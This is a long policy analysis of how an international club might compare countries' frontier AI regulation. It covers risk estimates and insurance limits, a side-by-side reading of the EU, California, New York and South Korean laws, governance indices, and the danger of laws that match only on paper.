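Cybercrime is probably the easiest of the severe risks to model, because past attacks and ransom payments provide data. There is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics. If a pandemic of this kind would cause $10 trillion of damage, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 gives an expected harm of $1 billion a year, and a chance of one in a million gives $10 million. A club would have very little evidence for choosing between those two estimates.

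Setting such a number would also require knowing how much of the harm a country's rules prevent. The cyber model starts from benchmark scores and has no input for law, so it would give two countries with equally capable AI models the same figure whatever their rules.

### Insurance premiums

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so its premium is more credible than a consultant's estimate. But many insurers are choosing not to price AI risk at all. In 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard forms American insurers use heavily, introduced an optional exclusion for losses arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The insurer Berkley wrote its own "absolute" AI exclusion. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) has seen more and more insurers ask state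 regulators for permission to use the ISO exclusions. Regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, according to *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026).

Some cyber and property policies may still pay for losses involving AI, and governments could help a market to develop, as Allen (2026) proposes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. But severe risks would still be hard to insure. In October 2026 the developer Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's insurance has already not fully covered one loss,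 a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

Even a policy that covers catastrophes pays only up to its limit, so the premium leaves out everything above that. Suppose a developer has a policy with a limit of $500 million and faces two possible accidents:

| Accident | Chance per year | Damage | Expected harm per year | Insurer's expected payout per year |
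|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $0.5 million |
| Both | | | $1,001 million | $1.5 million |

The insurer would charge $1.5 million plus something for its costs and profit, which is less than 1 per cent of the expected harm. If new safety rules halved the chance of the catastrophe, they would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $250,000. The developer also has little reason to buy a much higher limit, since its owners would lose no more than the company is worth if a claim bankrupted it.

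Premiums also depend on who can sue. If a government shields its developers from lawsuits, their liability insurers will have fewer claims to pay and can charge less. A club that took low premiums as a sign of safety would reward that country for leaving victims without compensation.

### A charge does not make the model safer

Suppose a club nevertheless settles on a number. A developer moves to a country without testing rules and saves $20 million by skipping safety work on a new model. The club charges it $20 million for access to members' markets. The developer has gained nothing by moving, and its competitors inside the club are no longer at a disadvantage. But the charge does not make the model any safer, and if it could help an amateur make a pathogen before the developer paid, it still can.

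A carbon payment can undo the damage because a tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever a plant emits it. If an importer pays €80 and the EU spends the money on cutting a tonne at another plant, the climate is no worse off. If the AI club spends its $20 million on testing another developer's model, that may make the other model safer, but it doesn't make the first one any safer.

The club could instead spend the money on vaccines or cyber defences, which would offset some of the risk by reducing the damage if the first model were misused. But the club would not know how much it needed to spend, because the $20 million is only what the developer saved. The skipped work might have prevented $1 million of expected harm or $10 billion.

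A larger charge could change what the developer does. If the club charged $40 million and waived the charge for developers that did the safety work, doing the work would be $20 million cheaper than skipping it. Even this may be too little, because skipping tests also gets a model to market sooner. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that delaying a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position. The club would also have to check that each developer did the work before waiving the charge. Once it can check that, it could make the work a condition of access instead, so that no developer could pay to avoid it.

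### Rough numbers and discretion

A supporter of numbers could reply that the club has to compare countries somehow, and that a rough number may be better than an official's discretion. An official could use that discretion to admit an ally with weak rules and exclude a rival with strong ones. If the club publishes a formula, an excluded country can at least check and dispute the inputs. Murray and colleagues defend their own figures similarly, arguing that exact numbers help experts find where they disagree.

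A rough number is more useful when its errors are small compared with the differences between countries. Suppose the true expected harm is 10 in one country and 20 in another, and each estimate is equally likely to be a third of the true figure, exactly right, or three times too high. Three of the nine possible combinations put the countries in the wrong order, which is a lower error rate than tossing a coin and may well be lower than a biased adjudicator's.

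But the errors would probably not be random. A government under review would argue for whichever method made its developers look safest, and based on the ransomware results, it would choose language models over human experts. Officials would still be using their discretion, but in choosing the inputs, where outsiders are less likely to notice, so I expect the formula would look more objective than it was.

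Rough numbers work better for deciding whom a rule covers. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A regulator can apply both thresholds without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, although neither measures danger.

### Minimum requirements and tiers

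A club could use a list of minimum requirements instead of a number and admit only countries that meet all of them. The list needs no common unit because exceeding one requirement cannot make up for missing another. If testing is on the list, a country that does not require it is excluded, however much its developers spend on paperwork.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that many frontier AI rules already require incident reporting, so it would be a natural item to include. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, while the EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. New York's deadline is therefore longer than the EU's for infrastructure and shorter for the other two. Both would fail if the club required the shorter deadline for each type of incident, but both would pass if it accepted the longer one.

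The choice of risks matters just as much. If the list covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, both SB 53 and the EU code would pass. If it also required rules on harmful manipulation, a country with a copy of SB 53 would fail unless another of its laws covered manipulation.

The main drawback of a pass-fail test is that a country that meets nine requirements out of ten gets no more than a country that meets none. A country that passes also has no reason to do more. Tiers reduce both problems by attaching different benefits to different levels of regulation, so a country gains something each time its rules reach a higher level. But governments would have a new boundary to lobby over with each tier, and Nordhaus's objection to graded penalties applies here too, since some countries would settle for a middle tier.

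A club can limit that danger by basing each tier of access on what its benefits would let a country do. A country with no rules on severe risks could still sell translation software to members, since that would add little to those risks. But it could not buy the chips needed to train a frontier model until it met every minimum requirement for developing one.

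## Comparing the text of AI laws

If a club admits countries based on a list of minimum requirements, it has to check whether each country's law contains them. The text of the law is the easiest evidence to obtain, and a government that disputes the adjudicator's reading can cite the article it relies on. The adjudicator first picks the duties that matter and decides which documents count as law. It then records whether each law imposes each duty, on whom, and with what legal force and penalty.

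### Seven duties for frontier developers

CSIS compared nine sets of frontier AI rules, among them six US state bills, the EU code of practice and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Four duties appear in all nine, and three more appear in most of them. Together they make a reasonable list:

- Safety framework: the developer writes down which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of capability.
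- Risk assessment: it examines what harm a particular model could do.
- Mitigation: it takes steps to reduce the risks it finds.
- Publication: it makes the framework public, usually with commercial secrets removed.
- Incident reporting: it tells the authorities when something serious goes wrong.
- Security: it protects the model's weights from theft.
- Whistleblower protection: it may not punish employees who report dangers.

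A list of duties drawn from existing laws makes those laws look better than they are. CSIS describes the shared duties as the minimum that everyone involved could agree to, and finds that the state bills that passed were modest and matched what companies already did.

Adding an eighth duty, evaluation by an independent third party, would change the results. Legislators included this duty in drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but later removed it. Illinois kept it in S.B. 315, which it approved in 2026. The EU code includes it, but a developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if no suitable evaluator is available. A club that required independent evaluation would therefore reject a country whose law copied California's or New York's but might accept one whose law copied Illinois's.

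### Which documents count as law

Governments use the phrase "AI regulation" loosely. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which sorts AI rules by eleven features such as enforcement and sanctions, gives the example of Britain's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". The British approach contains no binding requirements, whereas the EU's AI Act comes with fines. People who hear both called "regulation" may think the law protects them when it does not.

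The taxonomy therefore leaves out voluntary guidelines and covers five early attempts at binding rules, from the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil. Only the EU's and China's rules are binding law today. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, Canada's bill stalled, and Brazil's has still not passed, so a comparison needs to state its date as well as define which rules count.

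As of December 2026, three of the four frontier laws compared here are in force. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk. CSIS's comparison is careful in most respects but dates the start of SB 53 a year late.

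### Four laws side by side

The Korean entries in the table mostly follow *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), and the others mostly follow CSIS.

| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | Yes | From January 2027 | Yes |
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the AI Office | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Operators of AI above 10^26 operations that meets two further tests |
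| Safety framework | Code only | Yes | Yes | Risk-management system |
| Risk assessment | Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigation | Act | Yes, through the framework | Yes, through the framework | Yes |
| Publication | Code only, as a summary | Yes | Yes | Results go to an authority |
| Incident reporting | Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security of weights | Act | Yes, through the framework | Yes, through the framework | Not established |
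| Whistleblower protection | Separate EU directive | Yes | No | Not established |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

A table with only "yes" and "no" would hide the fact that the EU column mixes a binding Act with a voluntary code. Under the Act, every provider of a covered model must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Only providers that sign the code promise to write a safety framework and publish a summary. Schwab and colleagues point out that a provider can use the code to help show that it complies with the Act, but following the code creates no legal presumption of compliance. Only official technical standards could create that presumption, and none exist yet for these models.

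California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it, update it every year and report its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025). These duties are binding, but developers have a lot of freedom in what they commit to in their frameworks, so a developer with an undemanding framework could comply in full.

The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million. Korea's maximum, which applies to a developer that ignores an order to correct a breach, is about $20,000. A club that recorded only whether a penalty exists would treat these penalties as equal.

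"Not established" in the Korean column is a weaker claim than "no". Schwab and colleagues searched Korean law for duties to report incidents and found none in the AI Basic Act or its implementing decree. They did not look for rules on weight security or whistleblowers, so Korea may have such rules even though they mention none.

### The same duty can cover different models

Both the EU and South Korea require developers to assess the risks of their most powerful models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so the developer must assess the model's risks unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, so the duty does not apply there.

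Schwab and colleagues explain that to fall in the Korean class, a model must cross the threshold, be state of the art, and pass a test of how severe its effects could be. Presumably a model could leave the class once newer models overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before. By contrast, the EU can designate a model that falls below the EU's own threshold.

CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that as of May 2026 about fifteen notable models lay between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds and three lay above 10^26. By that count, the EU's strictest duties cover about eighteen models and California's cover three. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often do not disclose how much computing power they used.

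California's revenue test narrows its law further. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations would be subject to the EU's full set of duties but only California's lighter ones.

The laws also differ in which harms they cover. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death or a violation of fundamental rights. A thorough risk assessment written for one law could therefore examine largely different dangers from one written for the other.

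An adjudicator can find all of these differences by reading the laws, but judging which threshold is right takes evidence about the models themselves. For example, the EU's duty covers models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but the Korean duty does not. This gap matters little unless those models can do serious harm.

### Similar subjects, different force

Schwab and colleagues applied this kind of coding on a much larger scale. In June and July 2026, five researchers read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU. They looked for provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and incident reporting. For each provision, they recorded the exact words, who had the duty and how binding it was. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence.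 Outside experts checked the results for every country.

The comparison found 382 provisions in 101 documents. The twenty jurisdictions look fairly similar in coverage, with sixteen addressing at least three of the four areas, but only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

The gap is clearest in the provisions on testing. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six of them in binding law. Most specify a type of test but not what result counts as a pass, and the evaluator is most often the organisation being evaluated. Two governments can therefore both truthfully say that their rules provide for safety testing, even if no model could fail under either set of rules.

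Counting provisions would mislead a club. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions and South Korea has 16. Twelve of the British provisions are binding, but they are all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Some of the Korean provisions do bind developers. A club concerned with frontier models should therefore prefer the Korean text, even though it includes no duty to report incidents.

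Coding the text also involves judgement. In their detailed findings, Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding duty to evaluate that reaches model developers, but in their summary they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty. If one research team can describe the article both ways, a government seeking access and a sceptical adjudicator can be expected to disagree about it. For a provision that could decide the case, a club would want at least two people to code the text separately before comparing answers.

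The choice of categories also affects who does well. Schwab and colleagues based theirs partly on the EU AI Act, and they acknowledge that this helps explain why the EU covers them most completely. A club led by the EU would have the same problem, because it would most naturally base its checklist on its own law. Foreign governments could then pass by copying the checklist's headings, while a country that controlled the same risks by other means would appear to have gaps.

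### Why one law is not enough

A jurisdiction's best-known AI statute may lack protections that its other laws provide, as the whistleblower row in the table shows. The AI Act contains few details on whistleblowers, but developers' employees in the EU can rely on a separate directive that CSIS calls quite strict. New York removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act, but its general labour law already protects employees who report serious dangers to public health or safety, so an adjudicator who read only the RAISE Act would underestimate New York's protections.

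Prabhakar and colleagues therefore propose judging a country's whole portfolio of official measures. Their method has 25 criteria for comparing eight jurisdictions: China, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They describe each jurisdiction's approach but have not yet scored a complete portfolio.

South Korea's rules on automated decisions about individuals are in its data protection law, so a comparison that covered only its AI Basic Act would miss them. China has no single AI law and spreads its duties across rules on content, platforms and cybersecurity, so a comparison of national AI laws would leave it out entirely.

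A larger portfolio also gives governments more room to choose flattering documents. Prabhakar and colleagues limit this by requiring the assessor to set a cut-off date and list every document before judging any of them. If a government published a helpful strategy paper after a poor result, it would not count until the next assessment. If the assessor cannot tell whether a provision exists, for example because there is no reliable translation, they record that the question cannot be scored instead of treating the provision as absent.

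The method also assesses legal force and detail separately. Singapore's guidance may describe a safety practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute, but a company can ignore it without penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute that lets the government request information and publicise non-compliance, but it contains no fines for companies. A single "binding law" column would not distinguish it from the EU AI Act.

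Legal texts are good evidence of an authority's powers, and a club can read them without visiting the authority. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the jurisdictions they studied had set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models that companies choose to submit, but cannot order a developer to change a model.

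Texts are much weaker evidence about how people behave. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although it is not legally enforceable. Rating rules by whether they are legally binding would underrate Japan if the expert is right. It would also overrate a country with a strict statute that nobody applies.

### Can California's law count for the United States?

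The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so its binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. If the club ignored state law, it would have almost no binding rules to compare for the country where most leading developers are based. Counting a state law such as SB 53 as American law would credit the federal government for a measure it did not pass and has tried to stop. According to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

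Comparative studies differ on whether to count rules that apply to only part of a country. Prabhakar and colleagues leave out state and provincial law unless the assessor declares at the start that it will count. Schwab and colleagues exclude the United States but record some local rules separately from national ones. In the United Arab Emirates, the only binding provisions they found are in the data protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial free zone. Leaving those out would suggest that the country has no binding rules for general-purpose AI. Crediting them to the whole country would be worse, because a company outside the zone may not have to follow them.

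In France and Germany, by contrast, all binding rules on general-purpose AI come from the EU, but they still bind French developers. A comparison should count any law that binds the developers the club is worried about, whichever level of government passed it.

By that standard, California has a good claim. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and a safety framework for a frontier model is useful wherever people use the model. New York's law will also reach companies based elsewhere. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply if it offered its model in New York, but the law might not cover a model that it trained and used only in Texas.

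The bigger weakness is that Congress can override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Overriding state laws could therefore make US rules weaker or stronger. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard.

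California also cannot negotiate for the country. A club would normally make its agreement with the federal government, which could not promise that California would keep SB 53 or enforce it. The club could still count the law, but only for the developers it binds and while it remains in force. If the House draft became law and suspended SB 53, the club could no longer count it from that day. Under the Senate draft, the club would have a new federal law to assess.

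## What national AI governance indices measure

An adjudicator who doesn't want to read every applicant's laws could use a governance index, which condenses the evidence about a country into a score or grade. Several exist, and some cover well over a hundred countries. But their makers did not design them for deciding club access, and a country can score well without having strict rules for frontier models or enforcing the rules it has.

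### Building a composite index

A composite index combines many measurements into one score. Its makers choose indicators, collect evidence on each, turn the evidence into numbers, and decide how much each number should count. Every step takes judgement, and different choices can change which countries rank highest.

The Global Index on Responsible AI is a useful example because its makers publish the whole calculation. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa produces it, mainly with money from Canadian and British government bodies. The second edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), scores 135 countries on 38 indicators. Seventeen concern government policy on subjects such as children's rights, transparency, and safety and security. Five concern civil society organisations, and 15 use outside data on general conditions such as the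 rule of law. The last indicator is a penalty for governments that use AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass biometric surveillance.

Researchers in each country looked for public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues explain the scoring in the accompanying methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). On each policy indicator, a country can earn up to 16 points for its laws, strategies and guidelines, and up to 6 for government initiatives, such as an oversight body or a training course. The researchers convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100. They then group the indicators into five dimensions: Trust and Safety, Inclusion and Diversity, ethics and the environment, work and skills, and the government's own use of AI. Within each dimension:

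dimension score = 0.6 × policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × general conditions

The overall score is the average of the five dimension scores, minus a penalty. The penalty is 4 per cent for one documented kind of unacceptable use and rises to 10 per cent for four or more.

### How little depends on safety rules

None of the 38 indicators is specifically about severe risks from frontier models. The closest is Safety and Security, which concerns AI systems in general. It is one of four equally weighted policy indicators that together make up 60 per cent of the Trust and Safety dimension, and that dimension is a fifth of the overall score. Safety and Security therefore counts for 3 per cent of the overall score, the same as the share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources. In principle, a country with no safety rules could score 97 out of 100.

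Making a safety rule binding hardly changes a country's overall score. For some types of document, a binding version earns 12 points and a non-binding version earns 11. That one point out of 22 raises the Safety and Security score by about 4.5 points but the overall score by only 0.14.

Adams and colleagues count initiatives without weighting them, so three training courses earn the same 6 points as an oversight body, a monitoring system and a certification scheme. Among countries with AI frameworks, they found training courses or workshops in 70 but independent oversight bodies in only 28. In 45 per cent of the cases where a framework covered a subject, they found no evidence that the government had implemented it.

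A country can score highly without any enforcement. Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not directly assess whether governance measures achieve their aims. Its makers wanted to track human rights, so it also covers gender equality and access to public information. These choices would be odd for an index of frontier safety.

### The same countries in different lights

The table gives some of the results. Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranks with 15 combinations of scales and weights to test how much their own choices affected them. The range leaves out each country's best and worst result.

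| Country | Overall score | Rank | Range of ranks | Trust and Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 75.26 | 1 | 1 | 75.75 |
| United Kingdom | 67.27 | 7 | 6–11 | 66.01 |
| United States | 53.34 | 27 | 21–33 | 59.21 |
| Hungary | 52.07 | 29 | 29–42 | 69.10 |
| South Korea | 47.69 | 37 | 37–44 | 63.52 |
| Singapore | 45.21 | 40 | 38–51 | 55.18 |
| China | 43.58 | 42 | 40–72 | 64.16 |

China ranks 15 places below the United States overall but scores higher on Trust and Safety. Its rank is also very uncertain. If a club admitted the top 50 countries, China's admission would depend on the weights chosen for the index.

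The United Kingdom ranks 30 places above South Korea, even though South Korea has a law that binds some developers of general-purpose models and the United Kingdom does not. The two countries score nearly the same on Trust and Safety. The widest gap between them is in Inclusion and Diversity, where the United Kingdom scores 77.77 and South Korea 35.83.

Much of Hungary's high score on Trust and Safety comes from EU law, which the researchers credited to every member state on all four of that dimension's policy indicators. This is reasonable, since EU law also binds developers in Hungary. But the index covers 21 member states, so an adjudicator who saw good scores for all of them would partly be counting the same few laws repeatedly.

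The penalty can also put open governments at a disadvantage. The Netherlands has the highest average dimension score of any country, 77.23, but drops to fifth after receiving the maximum penalty. The Dutch government publishes a register of its algorithms, which presumably makes misuse easier to document there than in a country that publishes nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

Other indices can rank the same country differently. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, reports that an annual index of democratic and rights-based AI policy placed the United States near the middle of its ranking, and that state laws may have helped. The Global Index places the United States in the top fifth but counts only national measures, so California's SB 53 does not affect the US score.

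### A readiness assessment without totals

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closer to what an AI club needs. It assesses how prepared 24 countries, including China, the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea, are for risks from frontier AI. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from Chinese universities and institutes wrote the report. One of its three co-leads is from the University of Cambridge, and the contributors include staff of Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud.

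The assessment has six first-level indicators:

- laws, regulators and other institutions
- the technical capacity to test AI systems and control their risks
- verification and compliance, such as outside checks on developers' safety commitments
- monitoring of risks and handling of incidents
- clear responsibility for AI agents, open models and supply chains
- cooperation with other countries, training and public information

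These divide into 22 secondary indicators, which are based on 130 yes-or-no facts. A country receives a tier from S, the highest, to D on each secondary indicator. The researchers assign tiers by checking conditions rather than adding up points, and they publish no overall scores or ranks. The results therefore can't be compared directly with the ranks in the Global Index, but a country also can't make up for a missing duty with a good strategy document.

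Whether a high tier requires enforcement depends on the indicator, as these conditions for Tier A show.

| Secondary indicator | What Tier A requires | Must an authority have acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and policies | An AI-specific rule or a bill before the legislature, plus a penalty, ban, investigation or regulatory meeting about a specific product | Yes, but a meeting is enough |
| Deployment controls | Arrangements for suspending or withdrawing AI systems, at least one actual intervention since 2024, and supporting rules | Yes |
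| Incident reporting | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of an authority receiving or handling a specific incident | Yes |
| Red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Published red-team results and tests of whole systems or agents | No |
| Independent verification | An official evaluation scheme, which may be voluntary, plus rules for ongoing supervision or published findings | No |

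Requiring a record of action is an improvement on counting documents. The World Internet Conference reports that about two-thirds of the countries reached Tier S or A for setting standards, but only around a quarter did for incident reporting and around a fifth for deployment controls.

Some conditions are still weak. A country could reach Tier A for laws and policies with an unpassed bill and one meeting between a regulator and a company. It could reach Tier A for red teaming without any law, because the evidence includes documents that companies publish about their own models.

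The report links five of the 22 secondary indicators, including red teaming, deployment controls and independent verification, to catastrophic and existential risks. But the conditions do not specify which dangers the tests or controls must address. Published tests for offensive language could count towards the red-teaming grade just as tests for help with biological weapons would.

### Scores that move when the law does not

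Ria, a software engineer in Chile, describes a much simpler scale in *AI Regulation Map*. Ria's online map rates 196 countries from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Three of them make up a maturity index: how comprehensive the regulation is, how many policy tools the government uses, and how much it enforces. A country with top marks for its laws and tools but the lowest mark for enforcement would still get 3.7 out of 5 on this index. None of the five dimensions is specifically about severe risks from frontier models.

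The language model Claude researches the scores and updates them every month, so the map is far more current than the Global Index. But nobody has audited the results, and Ria warns that the model can misread or miss things, especially in other languages.

A 5 on the map represents the current frontier, which the two or three most advanced jurisdictions set. If they adopt stricter rules, another country's score can fall even though its own law has not changed. Many policy indices use such relative scales. ESMAP's *How to score each indicator*, which describes an index of energy policy, gives 100 to the best performance observed in any country. OECD's *The climate actions and policies measurement framework* (2025) converts taxes, emission limits and public spending into a common score from 0 to 10. Carbon border charges still lack a way to equate these different policies, because the score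 only shows how strict a policy is compared with others in the sample and can't be converted into a price per tonne.

If a club scored countries by the number of safety duties they impose, as a percentage of the leading country's total, a country's score could change even if its own rules did not. A country with six duties would score 75 when the leader had eight, and 60 if the leader added two more. If the leader instead repealed two, the country's score would rise to 100 although no one would be safer, and the club would have relaxed its standards without deciding to.

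Relative scores do show when a country has fallen behind others, which matters because rules written for the models of 2024 may be inadequate for those of 2026. A club can keep its requirements current by setting a fixed list and reviewing it every year, so that governments would know in advance what they had to do to keep their access.

| | Global Index | Readiness assessment | AI Regulation Map |
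|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 135 | 24 | 196 |
| Structure | 38 indicators | 22 secondary indicators in six groups | Five dimensions |
| Result | Score from 0 to 100, and a rank | A tier for each secondary indicator | Scores from 1 to 5 |
| Coverage of severe frontier risks | No specific indicator | Five related secondary indicators | No specific dimension |
| Does a high score need enforcement? | No | On some indicators | Only above 3.7 |
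| Latest evidence | September 2025 | August 2026 | Monthly updates |

### When good scores hide a gap

Even with the right indicators and honest evidence, the way an index combines its scores can change which country ranks higher. Suppose two countries apply to a club that considers four duties. Country A has excellent rules on three but does not require developers to protect their models' weights from theft, while Country B has fairly good rules on all four.

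| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 100 | 70 |
| Incident reporting | 100 | 70 |
| Whistleblower protection | 100 | 70 |
| Security of weights | 0 | 70 |
| Average | 75 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 70 |
| Minimum | 0 | 70 |

An ordinary average ranks A above B, because A's high scores make up for its zero. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A minimum rule uses only a country's lowest score. Both of these methods rank B above A.

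The difference matters to a club because its members worry about what developers can get away with. A developer that wants to save money on security can move to country A, where the other three duties won't stop anyone from stealing its model. Once thieves have a copy, a prompt incident report won't get it back. An average score would let those three duties make up for the gap that attracts careless developers.

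Averaging a country's scores is easier to defend when one measure can substitute for another. If a country has weak rules on testing by developers but a well-equipped government laboratory that tests every model, the laboratory may make up for the weak rules. Judging each country by its lowest score would ignore the laboratory. It would also rank a country with 60 on every duty above one with three scores of 100 and one of 59, which seems unreasonable.

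The Global Index uses ordinary averages. When Adeleke and colleagues tried geometric means instead, the ranking changed more than with any other choice they tested, mainly because so many countries have zeros. This happened even though they softened the effect by adding 50 to each score before multiplying and subtracting 50 afterwards. With that adjustment, A would score 64 and B would still lead with 70. The published ranges of ranks leave out the geometric means, so they understate how much the ranking depends on the method.

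### What happened to Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business reports, which began in 2003, compared countries by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Governments came to use good ranks to advertise to investors. In 2012, Vladimir Putin set a target of raising Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in two cities could improve the whole country's rank. Some of the reforms were useful, but governments had a strong reason to start with what the bank measured.

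The people who produced the index also came under pressure. The World Bank suspended Doing Business in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the bank, later concluded that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition while the bank was seeking more capital from its member governments. China ranked 78th instead of 85th. The bank's chief executive at the time rejected the findings about her conduct. The bank discontinued the report in September 2021.

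Countries would have much more to gain from access to advanced chips than from a good rank in Doing Business, and the AI indices would be easy to game. Three training courses earn a country 6 of the 22 points on one policy indicator in the Global Index, or 27 on a 100-point scale. In the readiness assessment, a regulator can meet the missing condition for Tier A on laws and policies by calling a company in for a meeting.

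A rejected applicant would surely also question whether the indices' producers are impartial. British and Canadian government bodies fund the Global Index, which scores both countries, and an organisation based in China runs an assessment that includes China. Nothing suggests that any of the three governments influenced the results.

### Using an index as a first screen

The best argument for using indices is that they already exist and would cost a club almost nothing. Adams and colleagues found that 31 of the 135 countries they studied had no adopted framework on any of the 17 policy subjects. Such a country would be very unlikely to meet minimum requirements for frontier developers, so officials could spend their time on more promising applicants. The records behind the scores are probably more useful to a club than the scores, because local researchers have already found the relevant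 documents and read them in the original language.

A low score should still only prompt a question to the government concerned. Evidence collection for the Global Index ended in September 2025, before California's and South Korea's frontier laws took effect, and the next edition will cover the period up to September 2027. The readiness assessment is more recent, but it records a "no" whenever researchers find no evidence, which may only mean that a government publishes little. South Korea's modest rank shows that a cut-off could easily exclude a country with relevant rules.

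A high score should not exempt a country from a full review either. If the club never admits or rejects a country on its score alone, governments also have less to gain from raising the score without improving their rules.

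## Enforcement records and laws that match only on paper

A full review of a country's regime has to establish whether the country enforces its laws. A club that compares only the texts risks accepting paper equivalence, meaning laws that match in wording but not in practice. A government seeking access has a reason to offer this, because passing a law takes little effort and the country's leading developer has little reason to object to duties it expects nobody to enforce.

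### Six ways to match a law on paper

Suppose a club accepts California's SB 53 as meeting its standard, and a country that wants the club's chips passes a translation of it. An adjudicator with a checklist will find every duty in the translated law, but the government can still spare its developers most of the burden of complying.

A government can leave the regulator without staff or money, so that nobody reads the safety frameworks developers file. It can fund the regulator but never impose a penalty. Or it can enforce the law properly until the club grants access and then relax enforcement, hoping that members won't want to reopen the case. Governments can also delay duties for ordinary political reasons. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A club that had accepted those rules because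 of their original dates would have been relying on duties that did not yet apply.

A country could also copy the text of California's SB 53 without binding any domestic firm, because the law covers only developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. This would happen if the country's most advanced developer had never used more than 8 × 10^25.

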